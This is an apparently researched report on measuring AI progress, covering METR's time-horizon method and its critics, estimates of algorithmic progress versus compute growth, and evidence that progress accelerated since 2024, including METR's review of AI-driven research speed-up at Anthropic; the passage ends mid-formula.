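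METR also leaves failed attempts out when it calculates how long tasks take humans. In the original data for tasks longer than a minute, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. A task that half the testers could not finish is probably harder than the successful half's times suggest. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, the models' horizons rose by between 28% and 47%.

Without more data from METR, ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger testers took on the harder tasks. If they did, their speed would make those tasks look too short. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. So the reanalysis is good evidence that the doubling time does not depend on treating the human times as exact, but it can't rule out an error that grows with task length.

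### Tidy tasks with automatic marking

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. A program has to be able to mark the result, which leaves little room for judgement. The model does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone, it rarely has to conserve a scarce resource, and a single mistake seldom ruins the whole task. METR itself listed these differences in the original paper. Witkin concludes that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

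To test how much messiness matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of it, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But the models improved at similar rates on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks.

This is a reasonable answer about the pace within the suite, but even the messiest tasks in it were marked automatically. METR later found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still be too poorly written for a colleague to use. The chart is therefore better evidence about well-specified software tasks than about software jobs, but Witkin goes too far in denying that it measures much at all.

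### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

Lee gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At the doubling rate in Time Horizon 1.1, that is about 16 months of progress.

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires many tasks that are too long for the model, as well as shorter ones it can finish. Time Horizon 1.1 had few tasks that were too long for Opus 4.6, and none longer than about 30 hours. The 66-hour figure therefore comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the longest task in the suite.

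Choices in the analysis matter more when data are this thin. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14 and a half hours. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that limits extreme estimates, and the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. In a note that month, METR (2026) also tried other reasonable curves, which lowered some 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised some 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR adds that a different mix of tasks could often double or halve a horizon.

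Adding long tasks to the suite reduces the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon with the original suite and 2.3 times with Time Horizon 1.1. The uncertainty affects comparisons between models less than it affects each model's own figure, because unusually easy long tasks raise the estimates for all the strong models together. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope of their line than in any single point on it.

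### Is half the time good enough?

In May 2026, after the Mythos result, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. He argued that the models' main weakness is unreliability, which a chart of what they manage half the time does not address. Requiring a higher success rate can shorten a model's horizon considerably. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, from The Decoder, gives the first estimates for Opus 4.5 as 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, where older models had about the same horizon.

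The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs dependable work, but it has a statistical weakness. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the slope, so the same slope has to fit both short and long tasks. If a new model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same at short ones, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 80% horizon can then fall even though the model hasn't become worse at anything. METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the method's limits that the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% horizon, and that a more flexible curve would be better.

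METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also distort the result, since a model can't reach 99% if two tasks in a hundred are impossible. People also fell far short of 99%, failing nearly half of their attempts at the longer tasks, though some might have succeeded with more time or better pay. Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is of little use for judging whether one can leave a model unsupervised. The choice of success rate matters less for measuring the pace of progress, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at about the same rate.

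### Is every doubling the same size?

Each doubling of the horizon, such as from two hours to four, need not be an equal step in capability. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that a task's difficulty for a model rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes to do it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating each task's difficulty from the models' results and allowing the relationship to be nonlinear.

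Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to a straight line. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both show a tenfold gain on METR's chart. Their curve predicted results on tasks they had set aside better than a straight line did, on every measure they used. The improvement was largest for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4.

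This undermines the trend less than one would expect. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's estimated ability, which doesn't depend on converting difficulty into time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to the horizons from the straight-line method. The flat stretch is short, and a model's ability depends on its results on every task, so the straight line came close to the right ability even where it gave the wrong time. They do not dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that a suite with longer tasks could contain new flat or steep stretches, which a straight-line fit would hide.

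### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to benchmarks from other fields. Most developers publish only a total score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope. When only a total score is available, the paper assumes a slope of about 0.6, the average from METR's own tasks.

Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person one hour, and a model scores 70%. The log-odds of 70% are 0.85, and dividing by the assumed slope of 0.6 gives 1.4 doublings, so the model's estimated horizon is about 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the true slope were 0.3, the same score would mean a horizon of about 7 hours. The assumed slope therefore has a large effect on the estimated horizon, but it has less effect on the trend as long as the true slope stays about the same from one model to the next.

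METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a model might complete a day's programming but only a few minutes of some other work. A company therefore can't assume the software figure applies to its own field.

The method hardly works in some fields, because the time a person needs for a task is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main comparison if the slope relating task length to failure is below 0.25 for more than half the models. At that slope, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by only 28%. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found a weak link between human time and success in video understanding tests, and that a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found the same across a broad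 range of economically relevant tasks.

Witkin disputes that the other domains confirm the trend. In a reply published by Transformer, he argues that many task lengths in those domains are guesses, that the tasks are just as unrealistic, and that AI companies train heavily for all of these benchmarks. If so, the trends may agree partly because they share the same errors. The comparison does make it unlikely that rapid growth is a quirk of METR's tasks, but it gives little information about work that no benchmark covers.

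## How much of the gain comes from better methods rather than more computing power?

Language models improve partly because developers train them with more computing power and partly because they find better training methods. The split matters to anyone projecting past progress forward, because developers have to pay for more computing power with every new model, while a better method can be reused at no extra cost and can spread to rivals.

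Researchers measure better methods by how much training compute they save. A method that matches an older one's performance with half the compute counts as a doubling of efficiency. Researchers call these gains algorithmic progress, although the term also covers better training data. A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by all such gains since a reference year.

### How loss depends on parameters and data

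OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss using a pattern reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Each doubling of a model's parameters, data or compute cuts its loss by about the same percentage, and some of these trends held over more than a ten-million-fold range.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses to one formula:

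*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, in the training data. *E* is the loss that even the best possible predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to its limited data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text.

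DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla models used roughly the same compute but divided it differently.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |

Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher, which raises its loss slightly, but it was trained on more data, which lowers the loss by more. Overall, the part of the loss that training can remove falls from 0.18 to 0.16. With this small reduction, Chinchilla scored over 7 points higher than Gopher on MMLU.

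The losses in the table use constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a graph. It found that Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early. The constants from that program implied that the best balance was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. The corrected constants give about 20, in line with the original paper's other two methods.

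Developers now often deliberately train models on far more than 20 tokens of text per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained on extra text is cheaper to run, which can matter more than saving compute in training.

### What was known by the end of 2022

The rule for balancing model size against training text was itself a better method. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times the computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2.

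*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) measured the growth of training compute across 123 milestone systems. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards, or fourfold a year. For 16 very large systems released since late 2015, it doubled only every 10 months, or 2.3-fold a year. Sevilla and colleagues warned that this slower trend might be noise, and it proved a poor guide, because training compute for frontier language models has grown an average of fivefold a year since 2020.

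The best evidence on algorithmic progress came from image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt 15 image models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this figure could change by about a factor of ten with the choice of target performance. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but may need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Their statistical estimate, which did not depend on a single target, was that the compute needed halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

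Applying that nine-month figure to language models would give an estimated 2.5-fold yearly gain from methods. With compute itself growing fourfold a year, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year.

### The reference estimate for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, replaced this borrowed figure with a direct estimate. They kept Hoffmann's formula but multiplied parameters and data by efficiency terms that grow over time:

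*N*_eff = *N* × e^(*gt*) and *D*_eff = *D* × e^(*ht*)

Here *t* is the number of years since a reference date, and *g* and *h* are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. The loss then depends on effective parameters and effective data:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*_eff^*α* + *B* / *D*_eff^*β*

With the corrected constants, doubling the data cuts the third term by 22%. If later models achieve the same cut without more data, better methods have doubled their effective data.

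Effective data doubles when e^(*ht*) = 2, which takes ln 2 / *h* years. Because compute is proportional to *N* times *D*, effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h* and doubles every ln 2 / (*g* + *h*) years. For example, suppose effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data every 12. Effective compute then doubles three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their losses on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the losses of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

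By one estimate, better methods between 2014 and 2023 were worth about 22,000 times more compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. Measured in doublings, compute accounted for 58% of the combined growth and methods for 42%.

They also divided the improvement in prediction itself among the factors. Because the formula is not a simple sum, each factor's share depends on the order in which the factors change, so they averaged the shares over all possible orders.

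| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

(A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a running summary of it. An LSTM is an improved version. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can draw directly on any earlier part of the text.)

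By this calculation, methods account for 5% to 40% of the gains and compute for the rest. The share from methods was smaller in the later comparisons, probably because companies had begun to increase compute so quickly.

A weakness of the estimate is its assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho concedes that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of his estimate. At that rate, effective compute would take over six years to double.

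### Gains that grow with scale

Another approach is to rebuild the old methods and test them. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the switch from an LSTM, multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was only 7.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain, far short of 22,000-fold.

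They then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The transformer's advantage grows because its loss falls faster as compute increases.

As a simplified example of how this affects a yearly rate, suppose the old method needs *C*^(4/3) units of compute to match what the new one achieves with *C*.

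| Compute used by the new method | Compute the old method needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 100 |

If a developer adopts the new method and then increases compute fivefold each year, the measured gain over the old method grows by 71% a year, even though nobody invents anything else. The gain measured against last year's model, which already used the new method, is zero. In the researchers' extrapolation, one series of modern transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

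Extending the results to the compute typical of notable models in 2023 gives an estimated total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| Rebalancing parameters and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

The first two account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings, and both bring larger gains at larger scale. In a very small training run of about 10^16 operations, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that doubling every two years would bring over a decade.

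A single yearly rate of algorithmic progress can therefore overstate how much a small developer has gained from published methods. It can also lead readers to expect progress to continue at the same pace if compute stopped growing. If most gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow measured algorithmic progress, even if AI systems were doing much of the research.

The experiments clearly show the advantage growing at small scale, but the factor of 352 is much less certain. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate about 100,000-fold. They also had little published guidance on how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Epoch AI adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, so gains from scale cannot explain that improvement.

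### Better data

Better data could explain some of that improvement. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the oldest data to the newest was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, while switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

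Together, the newest recipe and data gained only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is less than the 44-fold that multiplying the two factors would give, because the gains overlap, as with Gundlach's improvements.

Patel and Han give good reasons not to apply their split to frontier models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits more from carefully selected text. Large models need so much text that strict filtering would leave too little and force developers to repeat it. Many improvements to the training recipe also mainly keep very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments with small models can't show. Even so, the result suggests that gains called "algorithmic" may come partly from better data. Ho and colleagues could not separate better data from better use of data either.

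### Higher estimates from capability scores

Estimates based on capability scores instead of loss tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that a model's capability rises by *k* units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of its training compute. It estimates *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, with an average of 0.168, because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute.

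Fivefold growth in compute would add 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27 units a year. The frontier gained about 0.55, so roughly half must have come from something else. The paper attributes 0.297 units a year to better methods. To get that 0.297 from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

Small changes in *k* change this figure a lot, because the calculation divides by *k*. Llama 2's *k* of 0.20 implies a 4-fold gain a year, while Llama 3.1's *k* of 0.12 implies a 20-fold gain. Across the three families, the plausible range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

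*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety organisation MIRI, estimates the gain more directly. For each level of capability, it tracks the least training compute any model had used to reach that level, and measures how fast that minimum fell. A weighted average across levels gives a fall of about 60-fold a year.

With so few models at each level, this method can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold efficiency gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 244-million-fold.

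Catching up with the best models is also easier than improving on them. A developer can train a small model on a larger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. This saves compute for the developer of the small model, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

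| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | × 1.6 | 1.5–1.65 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | × 2.1 | n/a |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | × 2.5 | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | × 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Capability scores | × 6 | 1–50 |
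| Epoch AI | One researcher's judgement, including post-training | × 10 | 2–50 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | × 60 | n/a |

The figures don't all measure the same thing, so they shouldn't be averaged. It seems likely that better methods produce a gain of several times a year at the frontier. One direct comparison supports this. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and scored far higher on MMLU. Epoch AI calculates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year from such comparisons.

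### How fast compute is growing now

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the fivefold growth in frontier training compute is 4-fold to 6-fold. The largest training run in its summary, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. If the trend continued until 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much compute as those of early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

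Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of nine months around 2027. If run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, though developers could compensate by using more chips.

Compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve 2.7-fold, so effective compute grows 13.5-fold, and methods account for 38% of its doublings. Their share would be 32% at Gundlach's rate and 59% at Epoch AI's tenfold guess. Better methods therefore probably account for between a third and three-fifths of recent growth, though each estimate is uncertain enough that the share could fall well outside that range.

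### What a fixed budget can achieve

Researchers can also look for better methods by holding compute fixed and seeing whether scores rise. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 7,000 versions of models released between 2022 and 2026, most of them open-weight. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2% of post-trained models exceed. With 10^24 operations, for example, that score was 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark.

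On four of six benchmarks, this upper limit stayed nearly the same from one period to the next, but on MATH it kept rising. The four stable results are compatible with a gain of several times a year, because most of the periods were only three months long. A 2.7-fold yearly gain amounts to just 1.3-fold in three months, which could easily change scores too little to notice. The rise on MATH is more informative, because it shows that developers were getting more mathematical ability from the same pre-training budget.

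### What the measure leaves out

Ho and colleagues deliberately counted only improvements in pre-training. Many of the largest recent gains came after pre-training, from reinforcement learning, tools such as web search, and longer reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pre-trained were already close to the upper limit on knowledge tests, but far below it in mathematics and following instructions.

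Researchers have tried to express some of these gains as the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that individual improvements made after pre-training were usually equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase. For early reasoning models, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated about a 10-fold increase on science and mathematics benchmarks. That is similar to the 7.2-fold increase that Ho and colleagues had estimated for the transformer, but a reasoning model also costs more each time someone uses it.

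Because of that extra cost, training compute alone is a poor measure of what developers and users spend. For example, OpenAI raised o1's exam score just by sampling more answers. A calculation based on training compute either leaves out such a gain or counts it as a better method. Progress in training also differs from progress in running models. For running models, *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes about a threefold yearly fall in price to more efficient algorithms.

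Post-training compute is even harder to track. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to calculate a reliable yearly rate. The only yearly figure in Epoch AI's review is threefold, from an Anthropic policy document that gives it as an informal estimate without explanation.

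## Has progress sped up since 2024, and is AI itself the cause?

Scores on public benchmarks began to rise faster in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. In November 2026 METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI to build them. The evidence for the 2024 speed-up is public and fairly strong, but the evidence for the one at Anthropic rests largely on models and documents that outsiders cannot see.

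### How to detect a change of pace

Suppose the best capability score is 100, 110, 120 and 135 in four successive years. The last gain is the largest, but it could come from one unusually good release. A straight line fitted to the four scores rises by 11.5 points a year and predicts 145 for the fifth year. Two lines that meet at 120 fit all four scores exactly and predict 150. If the fifth score is 150, the pace has probably changed, but if it is 145, the fourth model was probably just unusually good.

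A more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, including the noise, so the two lines' perfect fit to the first four scores is not evidence for them. Researchers therefore fit each curve only to the earlier releases and compare how far its predictions are from the later scores. They usually square the errors, average them and take the square root, which gives large errors extra weight.

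The record score can also start rising faster when no company has sped up. Suppose company A starts at 120 points and gains 10 a year, while company B starts at 110 and gains 15. B catches up after two years, and from then on the record rises by 15 points a year instead of 10. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined growth rate has moved towards tenfold as Anthropic's share of the total has grown.

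### The break in 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice the rate of about 8 points a year in the two years before. It also found a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons, starting in October 2024.

The April break looks large partly because the record had barely risen in the year before it. In the data Epoch AI published with this finding, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record 13 months later was only 127.3. But GPT-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score were five points lower, the record would have risen by more than six points in those 13 months, and the break would be smaller.

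Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested the change more formally on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the curves' formulas, *y* is the score, *t* is time, and the other letters are constants.

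| Curve | Formula | What it assumes about the pace |
|---|---|---|
| One line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with at most one break | One or two joined lines | May change once, on a date chosen to fit the data |
| Log-augmented line | *y* = *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
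| Quadratic | *y* = *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *y* = *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p* | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *y* = *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *y* = *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

They fitted each curve to the early releases, predicted the scores of the following six months, then added one more release and repeated this. They also removed data points to see whether a different curve would perform best. Because a company that releases models more often can seem to be improving faster, they prepared the data in four ways. One of these filled in a value for every day between records, so that a burst of releases would not count for more than a quiet month. Their main conclusions were the same each time.

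Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. On those three, giving reasoning models and other models separate trends produced the best predictions. Reasoning models began at a higher level than other models and improved about two to three times as fast.

Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the split, so the study doesn't show whether progress moved once to a faster pace or is still speeding up. Over five years, a steady pace of 15 points a year adds 75 points, while a pace that starts at 15 and grows by 20% a year adds 112. Testing on later releases doesn't remove hindsight, because the researchers included the reasoning split knowing by 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought of it.

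Reasoning training is also hard to separate from other changes. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning after pre-training. Because these changes happened together, the split can't show how much each one contributed.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its scores best. It tests models with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in slope would be hard to detect.

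### Do the three measures confirm each other?

The agreement between the other three measures is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. FrontierMath and the mock AIME contest count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index. METR uses its own tasks, but most are programming tasks that software can mark, and it tests many of the same models.

The three measures also concentrate on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because the answers are easy to check. If this training improves checkable work much more than other work, all three measures will show an acceleration while progress elsewhere continues at the same pace. Epoch AI makes this point about its own result. The agreement between the measures makes it unlikely that the acceleration is a quirk of one index, but it doesn't show that models began improving faster at other work, such as negotiating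 a contract.

If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, part of it may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on compute. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% gets a fiftyfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning, on top of its overall growth in compute, but it can do that only once. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time still equivalent to about tenfold a year, though on harder tasks.

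### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Before its planned stock market listing, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

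The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's data included unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR attributes the difference to the newer models.

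| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable analyses | n/a | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | n/a |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 1.3–3 |

In its overall judgement, METR compares the current pace with that of March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already faster than in the early chatbot years. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look too impressive. The index also covers only tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned the speed-up may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define.

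Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's team disagreed about some points. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

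METR concluded, however, that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" how much AI has accelerated the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public report described a large speed-up, but one that fell short of doubling the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

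The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic's Risk Report or see the unredacted version. METR's official position is more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the catastrophic risks from them were low.

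### A single step or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored about eight points higher on the company's index than Claude Opus 4.6 had two months earlier. At the old pace of about 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken about six months. One explanation is that Mythos was a much larger model and that its size raised scores once without changing the pace of later improvement.

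The result depends heavily on where one places the break. When Anthropic placed it at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. With the same scores but the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.3-fold. The later break gives a higher rate because it spreads the jump over only a few months. The short interval between ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave such a high rate for the same reason.

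By a rough calculation, a single jump could explain only part of METR's figure. Two months at the old pace would have added about 2.6 points, so Mythos scored about 5.4 points above the old trend. With that jump and no other change, Anthropic would have gained about 21 points in a year, or 1.35 times the old pace. METR's figure of 1.9 times the old pace means a gain of about 29 points. Subtracting the jump leaves about 24 points, which is still about 1.55 times the old yearly gain. A large jump combined with a smaller increase in the underlying pace would account for the full 1.9 times.

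In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who saw only the public models could reasonably believe there was a single jump at Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, a finding that also counts against model size as the main cause.

Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. On Epoch AI's public index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 in November 2025, when the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0. By June 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5, the highest score of any model measured by September. Anthropic gained about 13 points in seven months, while the top score rose about 9. A company that is behind can copy methods that have already worked elsewhere, so it can improve faster for a while without help from AI.

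This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. The tests may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to Anthropic's progress. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, so 1.9 is better read as one company's result than as the pace of the whole industry.

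### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but stresses that the number is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use the models as assistants and that the models rarely make fully autonomous contributions.

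Another rival explanation, besides faster growth in training compute, is faster growth in the compute that companies use for research. Denain and Wu, writing about newly listed AI developers, point out that before the final training run, a company runs experiments at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Compute for this work could grow faster than before even if the final runs stayed on their old trend. METR's statement about training compute does not rule this out.

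A standard formula from economics shows how much it could matter:

*R* = *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

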